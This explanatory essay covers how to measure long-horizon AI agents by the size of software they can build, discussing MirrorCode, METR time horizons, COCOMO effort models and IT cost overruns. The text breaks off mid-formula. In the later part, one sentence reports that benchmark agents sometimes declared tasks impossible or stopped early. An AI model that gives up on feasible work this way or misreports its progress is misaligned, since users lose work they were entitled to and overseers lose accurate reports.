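# Large software projects as a yardstick for long-horizon autonomous agents

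## Why measure an agent's autonomy by the size of software it can build?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a terminal and a file system, over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent can write a file, run it, read the error message and try again, for minutes or for weeks. Agents now finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so evaluators need a way to measure how much work an agent can complete without help. One approach is to measure how large a piece of software it can build. The research organisation Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a benchmark for this purpose. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* opens with the question of how large a software project AI can complete on its own.

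"Largest" has several meanings, and they come apart badly once a machine does the work. "On its own" is harder still.

### What an agent works with

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by putting it inside a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, carries out its commands on a computer and returns the results to it. Programmers use scaffolds such as Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. A test score reflects the model and the scaffold together, so the choice of scaffold can change the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff try each new model on a small set of practice tasks before the real test, so that they can pick a scaffold and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.

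An agent works on a codebase, which is a program's source code along with its configuration and tests. A test suite is a collection of small checks that run all or part of the program on known inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. A specification states what the program must do. It can be a paragraph from a customer or a document of several hundred pages that defines the exact output for every input. Programmers usually change a shared codebase by opening a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues review before anyone merges it.

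### Human hours, running hours and lines

A software task can be "long" because it would take a person a long time, because the agent runs for a long time, or because the finished product is large. One MirrorCode result includes all three measures. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job. The agent took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

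Running time is the easiest of these figures to misread. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was only about 42 minutes. At the time, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled human nearly five hours. That estimate, called a time horizon, measures the difficulty of a task, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's figures, which measure elapsed time in real use, including runs that users interrupt.

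Running time can also fall as agents improve, because better models finish sooner and several copies can work in parallel. Anthropic offers a fast mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times faster, which shortens the run without changing the model's ability. Nor does a long run show that an agent is making progress, since a stuck agent can also run for a long time. On one of the largest MirrorCode tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600, but the duration alone doesn't show how much it accomplished.

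Human working time is a better guide to difficulty, provided the parts of the work depend on each other. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The same condition ought to apply to software size, so 500 unrelated scripts would not count as a large program.

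### Lines of code and person-months

Program size is usually measured in lines of code. Counts normally exclude blank lines and comments, and often outside libraries. Lines are easy to count in any program whose source is open, but the count doesn't reflect difficulty. A thousand lines of web forms take a different amount of work from a thousand lines of a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. The count also varies with the programming language and the programmer's habits, and deleting 2,000 redundant lines lowers it even though that is good work.

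Agents make line counts even less reliable as a measure, because they can produce lines with almost no effort. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI tracks lines of code changed as one output of its research staff, but this count can rise simply because agents write wordier code. MirrorCode avoids the problem by basing each task's size on the length of the original program, which people wrote, rather than the length of the agent's copy.

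The usual unit of effort is the person-month, the work one full-time person does in a month, or about 160 hours (METR (2026) uses 167). It reflects difficulty better than a line count does, but it depends heavily on who the person is. The people METR hires to time its tasks have about five years of experience on average and start each task with no prior familiarity, so an engineer who already knew the codebase would be quicker. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons grow hardly changed under any variation of the analysis.

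Few people have been timed on work that lasts months. Lee (2026) calculated in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part. Evaluators therefore guess how long such work takes. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work on MirrorCode, said on Epoch AI's podcast that his estimate of "multiple weeks" for a 16,000-line C program was extremely speculative. Estimates for gotree range from 2 to 17 weeks.

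Both units fit a new program better than a change to an old one. An agent writing a new program chooses the structure itself, and the program's size reflects the amount of work reasonably well. In an existing codebase, a correct change may take a week of reading and come to only 20 lines. Most software benchmarks have tested small changes, such as fixing a bug or adding one feature, and many cap spending at between $1 and $10 per attempt. MirrorCode tasks require whole programs. An agent might do well at one kind of task and badly at the other, so a claim about the largest project an agent can handle needs to specify whether the agent started from scratch.

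Evaluators must also choose between a yardstick and a milestone. A yardstick is a graded scale for comparing agents over time, while a milestone is a single stated achievement that has either happened or not, such as "an agent has written a working web browser from a published specification". Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to say AI is speeding up or slowing down, one needs a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of heat. Lines of code and person-months have equal steps, but they measure size and labour. Nobody knows whether going from 10,000 lines to 20,000 takes more or less ability than going from 20,000 to 30,000. A milestone doesn't need equal steps, but it gives no information until someone reaches it, and whether it has been reached depends a good deal on its wording.

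### Autonomy as help that nobody had to give

Suppose an agent builds a 12,000-line booking system for a chain of veterinary clinics, and the system passes all its tests. The office manager might have written two pages about what the receptionists need and heard nothing more until the system was ready to use. Or an experienced engineer might have picked the database, divided the work into sixty pull requests, read every one, sent back a third of them, and spent two evenings finding out why double bookings slipped through. The finished programs could be identical line for line, but only the first case shows high autonomy. In the second, the agent was a fast programmer under close supervision, and the engineer supplied most of the judgment.

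Help given before or after a run is harder to spot than help given during it. The engineer might write a 200-page specification and 3,000 tests, then leave the agent alone for the whole build. Or a colleague might spend a month on repairs after the agent has declared the job done. Autonomy here means how much work an agent completes without a person steering, correcting or rescuing it, so an account of it has to cover what people did before and after the run as well as during it. MirrorCode permits no help during the run, but it gives the agent substantial help in advance through documentation and a working copy of the original program, which the agent can query without limit.

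Anthropic's researchers similarly treat autonomy as a feature of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product all shape. Among the company's own staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest class of tasks doubled. This is good evidence of growing autonomy, but a count of interventions alone can mislead. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Yet experienced users were also more likely to let it act without approving each step, having switched to watching it and stepping in. Interruptions also range from trivial to decisive. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 7% came from users who already had what they needed.

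Scoring the code of an agent's scaffold, as *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes, is cheaper and safer than running the agent on a task. The score could show how much freedom the design allows, but not how large a project the agent would finish.

### The case for software

Software projects test agents on work that people pay for and already use agents to do. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by agents on its public interface, software engineering made up almost half. That share is somewhat inflated because programming takes many small actions, but no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic has also reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, more than doubled after late 2025. However, a task's price is a poor guide to its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer,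 a benchmark that assigns each task a monetary value, OpenAI found that the value did not correlate with a model's success rate. One of the main researchers behind METR's time-horizon work wrote in January 2026 that he still did not know why.

Software also comes in a wide range of sizes. Adamczewski hoped MirrorCode could use a single set-up for programs from ten lines long to the tens of millions of lines in something like the Linux kernel. Few other kinds of work offer the same sort of task across such a wide range. Much of the marking can also be automated. MirrorCode compares an agent's program with the original on tests the agent never sees while it works, so a program that has only memorised the visible answers fails.

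Software projects also leave records of the human effort that went into them. Version-control systems log who changed which lines and on what date, and large projects leave behind budgets and staff lists. An evaluator can use these records to estimate how much work a project took, even if nobody would pay to have people repeat it. The estimate is rough because the logs record dates, not hours.

The last argument is that an agent able to build large systems alone might speed up the development of its successors, because much of the work inside AI laboratories is software engineering. This possibility makes the measurement relevant to risk. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company reported that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. It also said that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries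 out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Building a large software project closely resembles the engineering part of AI research but only weakly resembles making those decisions.

### Is software too easy to check?

Software is convenient to measure because a computer can check whether a program compiles and test it in seconds, but this may also make it unrepresentative of other work. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones. This works best where a computer can tell success from failure. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have accelerated on work that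 is harder to verify. METR's time-horizon author adds that AI companies can train on any task a computer can grade. To avoid overstating the models' abilities, an evaluator has to build tasks more realistic than the companies' own training material, which is hard.

The evidence for a gap is fairly good. METR reports that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but that horizons for computer work that depends on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter. Its newest tests include tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the better models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, so judgment is improving too. In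 *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own organisation's regular work, from graphic design to planning research, and the best models scored 65% on average.

How much this matters depends on what one wants to infer. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argued on the podcast that a benchmark result is only meant to support claims about similar tasks. If agents can build any program that comes with an exact specification, that is worth knowing in itself. Adamczewski was less comfortable. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy than followed. He suspects that long, messy work may be inherently hard to capture in a benchmark.

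Burnham's position seems right for comparing agents and for questions about engineering inside AI companies, where the work is software anyway. Adamczewski's worry applies when someone infers from "agents can build a 100,000-line program" that "agents can run a three-month project in law or medicine". Even software is only partly checkable. Tests can show that a program gives the right output today, but they reveal much less about whether another programmer could extend it next year, or whether the customer asked for the right thing. Those questions grow with the project, so large projects may resemble other long work more than small coding tasks do, though they are also harder to grade.

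### Agents in December 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's original plot had shown the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Results from real workplaces are more modest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two strongest on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that agents at OpenAI finished 46% of research tasks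 of two to four hours without human help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. People disagree about how to interpret the gap between benchmark tasks and the ones employees assign.

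## What makes large software projects hard for people?

Ten programs of 1,000 lines each are usually less work than one program of 10,000 lines. The small programs never have to fit together, and nobody has to keep more than one in mind. In the large program, a decision about how to store dates can break code that somebody else wrote a year earlier. One programmer can do all the work on a small program, but teams building very large systems include testers, database designers, technical writers and other specialists. Software engineers have studied these effects for decades through essays, interviews and cost records. This evidence all comes from human teams, so it reflects both the difficulty of the software and the limitations of the people who wrote it.

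### Essential and accidental difficulty

Frederick Brooks (1987), in *No Silver Bullet*, an essay that first appeared in 1986, divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties belong to the problem itself. In a payroll program, somebody has to work out how to tax an employee who moves to another region in the middle of a month, and no tool makes that question go away. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as a slow computer or an awkward programming language, and better tools can remove them. ("Accidental" has its old philosophical sense here, meaning incidental.)

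Brooks used this division to predict that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. If accidental difficulties take up half the work, removing all of them only doubles productivity. A tenfold gain is possible only if they take up at least nine-tenths. Brooks thought the best inventions had already been made. High-level languages, which let programmers write in terms closer to the problem than to the machine, had raised productivity at least fivefold by most accounts. He didn't measure how much accidental difficulty remained, so the prediction rests on his judgment.

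In his view, four properties make software hard in essence. It is complex because no two parts are alike, since programmers merge similar parts when they find them. A larger program therefore has more distinct parts, and the number of ways they can affect each other grows faster than the number of parts. Software must also conform to rules and interfaces that other people designed, often for arbitrary reasons. It keeps changing because users of a successful program find new uses for it and because it outlives the machines it first ran on (Lehman's laws of software evolution start from the same observation). Software is also invisible. No single drawing shows how all the parts of a program depend on each other, whereas a floor plan shows an architect where two rooms collide.

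Brooks expected little from artificial intelligence. He was writing about the speech recognition and rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s, and he argued that the hard part of building software is deciding what to say, so a machine that makes it easier to say gives only small gains. That is a good argument about a tool that turns a finished design into code, but a weaker one about an agent that also proposes, tries and revises the design. An essential difficulty is part of the problem itself, but that doesn't mean only a person can deal with it.

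Brooks thought the hardest single part of building software was "deciding precisely what to build". An evaluator who gives an agent an exact specification, or a working program to copy as in MirrorCode, has already done that part. Brooks also noted that even a mathematical proof that a program is correct only establishes that it meets its specification.

### Seventeen large projects

Brooks argued mainly from experience, whereas Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988), in *A field study of the software design process for large systems*, interviewed people who worked on 17 large projects. The projects came from nine companies, according to Atwood, Burns and colleagues (1995), in *Prototyping Considered Dangerous*. Most were military systems that took hundreds of people five years or more, as Johnson notes in *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, a web page of excerpts and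 comments. Interviews are useful for learning how a project goes wrong, but people explain trouble with hindsight. Because every project was large, the study can't show that size caused the problems.

Curtis and his co-authors found that domain knowledge was thinly spread. This is knowledge of the field the software serves, such as how a telephone company bills its calls. One participant told them that "writing code isn't the problem, understanding the problem is the problem". On about a third of the projects, a single designer had remarkable control over the direction and outcome, and colleagues sometimes said this person had saved the system. Such designers stood out for their superior knowledge of the domain. Customers could have helped spread that knowledge by telling developers how they would use the system, but they seldom did.

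Requirements also changed and conflicted. Atwood and colleagues explain that people sometimes rethink an earlier decision, but more often the organisation around the system changes while developers are still building it. Developers also learn more about the problem as they work, which creates new requirements even when nothing outside has changed.

The third finding was that communication usually broke down because each group had its own picture of the system and didn't realise how much the other groups' pictures differed, and seldom because one group forgot to talk to another. Groups could exchange messages for months and still build parts that didn't fit together. Conway's law describes a related tendency for a system's structure to copy the lines of communication among its builders.

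Surveys published decades later still found trouble with requirements. In *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016), a survey of practitioners in Germany, respondents most often called incomplete or hidden requirements and "moving targets" (requirements that keep changing) critical problems. However, they disagreed that weak knowledge of the customer's domain was a problem in their projects, which conflicts with the earlier interviews. Perhaps they knew their customers' business better than defence contractors knew air combat, or perhaps they misjudged how much they didn't know.

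Small organisations have these troubles too. *Towards Guidelines for Preventing Critical Requirements Engineering Problems* (2016) lists moving targets and poor communication with the customer among the critical problems in large organisations, and its lists for small ones are much the same. Changing requirements seem to trouble projects of every size, but in a five-year project they have more time to change, and there is more finished code that a change can undo.

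### How effort grows with size

USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives a formula for the effect of size on effort. COCOMO, short for Constructive Cost Model, estimates the work in a project as

effort = A × size^E × multipliers

Effort is in person-months and size is in thousands of lines of code. A is a constant for average productivity, set at 2.94. The multipliers adjust for factors such as how reliable the program must be and how capable the programmers are, and each equals 1 on an average project. The exponent E determines how fast effort grows with size. Doubling a program's length doubles the effort if E is 1 and more than doubles it if E is above 1. Economists call the second case a diseconomy of scale. The Center fitted the model to records of 161 projects.

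E starts at 0.91 and rises with five ratings: how unfamiliar the product is, how rigid its requirements are, how many architectural risks remain unresolved, how poorly the people cooperate, and how immature the organisation's procedures are. With the best rating on all five, E stays at 0.91, so a larger project takes less effort per line than a smaller one. Average ratings give an E of about 1.10, and the worst give about 1.23.

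For an average project, with E at 1.10 and every multiplier at 1, the formula gives 2.94 × 10^1.10, or about 37 person-months, for 10,000 lines of code. For 1,000,000 lines it gives 2.94 × 1,000^1.10, or about 5,870 person-months. A hundred times the code therefore takes about 158 times the effort. The calendar months in this table come from a companion formula in the same manual.

| Lines of code | Person-months | Calendar months | Average staff | Lines per person-month |
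| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 37 | 12 | 3 | 270 |
| 100,000 | 466 | 26 | 18 | 215 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,870 | 58 | 101 | 170 |

(The model's person-month has 152 hours, so the effort figures would be about 5% lower at 160 hours.)

Three people can write the smallest of these programs in a year, while the largest takes about a hundred people almost five years. The USC Center for Software Engineering attributes diseconomies of scale mainly to communication and integration. A larger staff has more pairs of people who need to talk, which is part of the reasoning behind Brooks's law that adding people to a late project makes it later. Each new part also needs extra work to design, test and maintain its connections with the rest.

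The model accounts for changing requirements by adding discarded code to the project's size. If a team delivers 100,000 lines after discarding another 20,000 because the requirements changed, the project counts as 120,000 lines. At an exponent of 1.10, that raises the estimated effort by about 22%.

The formula's estimates for very large programs depend on E. At a million lines, the best ratings give about 1,580 person-months and the worst about 14,000. Researchers don't agree that E is usually above 1. Kitchenham (2002), in *The question of scale economies in software*, asked why they could not agree, and Comstock, Jiang and Davies (2011), in *Economies and diseconomies of scale in software development*, still saw no consensus. Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, had tried to reconcile the two views with a model that allows both economies and diseconomies.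 That is plausible, because a small project that grows can spread its start-up work, such as setting up tools, over more lines, while a project that is already large spends more effort on communication and integration.

The data sets cover different kinds of software, but part of the disagreement is statistical. Researchers usually plot effort against size on logarithmic scales and fit a straight line, whose slope is the exponent. *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted*, a 2016 blog post, describes one problem with this method. If the recorded sizes contain errors, an ordinary regression makes the slope too shallow, so a true exponent of 1.10 can come out below 1. *Interpretation Problems Related to the Use of Regression Models* (Jørgensen and Kitchenham, 2012) also questions using regression to settle the disagreement. In addition, every point on the plot is a different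 project. Companies may give their largest projects to their best teams, and they abandon some of the worst projects before anyone records a final size. The fitted line therefore can't show what would happen if the same team made the same program larger.

So the factor of 158 is one model's average, and the true figure could plausibly be 100 or less. Research on agents has nonetheless adopted the idea of a diseconomy. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 tasks that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours, treats as established that effort grows non-linearly with size.

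### Overruns

People often cite cost overruns as proof that large software projects go badly. The most famous figures come from the CHAOS reports of the Standish Group, a consultancy. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) reports that in one Standish survey, troubled projects cost on average 189% of the original estimate, and those that were completed delivered 61% of the planned features.

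Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006) found Standish's cost figure much higher than those in other studies of the period, and argued that the way Standish chose and questioned its respondents probably over-represented problem projects. The figure's meaning is also unclear. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* gives it once as the total cost, which would be nearly double the estimate, and once as the overrun, which would make the total nearly triple the estimate. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) criticised Standish's categories. A project that finishes on time and within budget but lacks some features fits none of them, and the measures leave out projects that cost less than planned.

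The CHAOS figures are therefore a poor guide to how often projects fail. Respondents' explanations of the causes have held up better. They mostly blamed a lack of user input and incomplete or changing requirements, which is consistent with later field studies.

Project records are more reliable. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared budgets with actual costs for 1,471 projects, which cost $167 million on average. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six exceeded its budget by an average of 200% and its schedule by almost 70%. At the clothing company Levi Strauss, a project with a budget below $5 million led to a $192.5 million charge against earnings. Public agencies ran 92% of the projects, though the study found little difference between these and the rest. *Overspend?* (2013) describes a similar pattern in the public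 sector, where the typical project met its budget but 18% went far over, by 130% on average.

The largest of these data sets has 5,392 projects that ended between 2002 and 2014. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its managers had estimated, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, because a few overruns were enormous. In the most extreme case, a small customisation job with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000.

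Among projects that cost at least twice their estimate, overruns follow a power law, in which extreme values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. The fitted exponent implies that about 41% of these projects cost at least four times their estimate, about 41% of those cost at least eight times their estimate, and so on. Overruns across all projects are probably worse, because only 29 of the 367 companies asked for data shared it, and cancelled projects are missing.

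Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that the tail comes from dependencies between components. They simulated projects of 300 components, in which about half the components had no dependencies and a couple were linked to dozens of others. In each run, one random component went over budget and passed the overrun to everything connected to it. Over 5,000 runs, the total costs had a tail much like the real one. But the researchers assumed that each overrun passes from one component to the next in full, so the simulation shows only that dependencies could produce such a tail.

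When they divided the projects into three groups by estimated cost, the tails of the overrun distributions did not differ significantly, so their data don't show that large projects are especially prone to disaster. This doesn't contradict COCOMO, because an overrun measures how far a project missed its estimate, not how hard it was. Managers who expect a large system to cost more per line can budget for it. Many of the projects were also fairly small (the median estimate was $0.7 million), and many involved company-wide systems for supply chains or personnel, where much of the work may be adapting bought software. Overruns are good evidence that people can't predict software costs, but much weaker evidence of how difficulty grows with size.

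### Which of these difficulties could an agent escape?

Some of these difficulties come from the software, some from human limits and some from the world the software serves. The difficulties in the software are its many different parts, the dependencies between them and the arbitrary rules of outside systems. An agent faces these three just as a person does. It may work through them faster, but a faulty component still damages whatever depends on it.

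Memory, staff turnover and the need to talk are human limits. The computer scientist Dror Feitelson points out that nobody can understand a whole large system the way they understand a single function. Programmers therefore rely on abstractions that the code may not record. Brooks wrote that having so much to learn makes turnover a disaster. He called "invisibility" an essential difficulty of software, but it is partly a human limit too, because he was describing a mind that thinks best in pictures, and an agent may not need them.

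In principle, agents could avoid much of this. An agent doesn't resign, and a company can run many copies of one that works well, whereas the exceptional designers in the 1988 interviews were scarce. Every copy also has the same broad knowledge of tax law or telephone billing from its training, so published domain knowledge is no longer thinly spread, although the unwritten knowledge of a customer's staff still is.

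Limited memory is harder for agents to avoid. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The models that Desai and colleagues tested could hold between about 200,000 and one million tokens (fragments of words), while a million-line program has about ten million, at around ten tokens per line. An agent therefore has to read such a program in pieces and keep notes. If the notes are poor, each new session is like handing the project to a new employee, which might happen hundreds of times over a long project.

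A single agent that did all the work would have no colleagues to communicate with, but this might reduce the effort less than expected. If E fell from 1.10 to 1, COCOMO's estimate for a million lines would drop from 5,870 person-months to 2,940. That reduction covers both communication and integration, and the agent would still have to do the integration. Agents also have weaknesses that Curtis and his co-authors did not report in their engineers. In *SWE-Marathon*, where every agent solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, agents often failed because they checked their own work badly, declared a task impossible or stopped too early.

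The remaining causes come from outside the project. Users change their minds, governments pass laws and companies merge. In 2007 Emirates Bank was replacing its core banking system when it announced a merger, so the new system had to serve two banks and the project doubled in size. Flyvbjerg and Budzier count it as a success because its managers resisted other changes and finished only 18% over the original cost. An agent could not have prevented the merger, but it could reduce the work lost to such changes, since discarding 20,000 lines matters less when they took an afternoon to write.

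If code took little effort to write, it would also be easier to follow the advice of Brooks, who thought that clients can't fully specify a modern system until they have tried some versions of it. Atwood and colleagues warn that a trial version can hide the assumptions behind it. They imagine a system for ordering telephone services whose developers have assumed that each customer completes an order in one call. The prototype takes a few hours to build and seems to work, but testing shows that customers often have to call several times to gather the information they need. An agent could quickly add a way to save unfinished orders, but only after somebody had noticed the repeat calls.

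## Is a large project only a longer task?

COCOMO relates a program's size to hours of human work, and METR's time horizon relates those hours to an agent's chance of success. If both relations held at every size, an evaluator could test agents on tasks of a few hours and extrapolate to their chance of finishing a million-line system, without ever assigning them a large project. This extrapolation only works if an hour of work on a large project is about as hard for an agent as an hour on a small one.

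### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They first collected 170 tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Writing a script to convert data between two formats, with only examples to show the rule, takes about an hour. Making a trading simulator run 30 times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours.

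Skilled people then do the tasks while being timed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. METR's researchers estimate the length when they have no successful human time, as they did for 21 tasks in the original set.

Agents attempt each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, such as the speed of a program, an attempt succeeds if its score reaches a threshold that represents human performance.

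The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each agent's results:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that make the agent's record most likely. The 80% time horizon, found by setting success to 80%, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

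An agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1 has a predicted success rate of 80% on a one-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be 15 minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliable they are on short tasks.

### From two seconds to 27 hours

The 50% horizon of OpenAI's models rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Across the models in between, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. Among models from 2024 alone, it doubled every 143 days, which is closer to the four-month doubling that Newsroom America attributed to the original plot.

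By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure agents' abilities. METR (2026) added tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. Weeks later it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that the set had few very long tasks and that the time humans would need for them was often a guess. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

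In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, but they were weaker on tasks that call for judgment.

Twenty-seven hours is about a sixth of a person-month. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) describes the tasks that recent models can finish as about a working week long, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half days. Faisal also reports that most human times in the new set are estimates, and METR's earlier estimates were rough. About 80% of them fell within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160.

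### How firm are the figures?

METR (2026) examined its modelling choices in March, when the set had about 230 tasks. The selection of tasks mattered most, often changing the estimated horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Without METR's public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the difference came from a few public tasks in machine-learning research, on which the model had improved sharply. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

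Fitting a logistic curve can also distort the horizon estimates, because agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. The curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the success rate it predicts for long tasks. To test the effect, METR's analyst counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved Opus 4.6's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

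The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If the tasks at some length are easy for machines, every model's horizon rises together and the growth rate hardly changes. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis included the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. This changed the doubling time by less than 10% and widened the confidence intervals around individual horizons by 14%.

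METR bases a task's length only on the people who finished it, and in the original study only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. A task that half the people who try it fail is probably harder than the successful times suggest. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the longest tasks look too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

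### Are human hours the right unit?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's data on how long people take to finish tasks is too poor for the graph to mean much. METR used only about three successful times per task, from people it had recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. They worked on unfamiliar problems and were paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most could not expect to win. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors at resolving issues from METR's codebase. A "five-hour" task might therefore take a specialist one hour.

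Kwa and colleagues also ran agents on the same issues. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the engineers' times predicted. The horizon is therefore a reasonable measure in contractor hours, and METR itself tells readers to think of a new hire or a freelancer. Readers who take it to mean a specialist's hours will overestimate the agent.

Defenders of the graph usually reply that its slope matters more than its level. If every task takes a fifth of the listed time, every horizon is five times too long, but the doubling time stays the same. Nathan Witkin answers that the error need not be uniform, because specialists may save more time on long tasks than on short ones. That is a fair point. Suppose specialists took one hour on a one-hour task but only 10 hours on a 30-hour task, with the saving growing smoothly in between. In specialist hours,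 a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 5.3 months. Growth would be slower but still exponential, so Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark shows almost nothing goes too far.

Human time could also be a bad measure because even a perfectly timed task may be long for people and easy for machines. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's model assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian let the data determine the line's shape and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes but rose in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an agent than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The time spent reading instructions might explain some of the flat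 stretch. The finding is mildly reassuring for large projects because human time does track difficulty above half an hour, at least up to the length of the longest tasks tested.

Tasks of equal length can differ in how hard they are for agents. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. At a given length, models did worse on the messier tasks, and Witkin notes that none passed 30% on the messier half. Performance improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves. A project that lasts months is likely to have many of these features at once, so its length in hours probably understates how hard it is for an agent.

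### A constant chance of fatal error

Why should agents fail more often on longer tasks at all? The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that the simplest possible theory might be enough. In each minute of work, measured in human time, the agent has the same small chance of making an error that ruins the task. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance with a half-life:

success = 2^(−t/T50)

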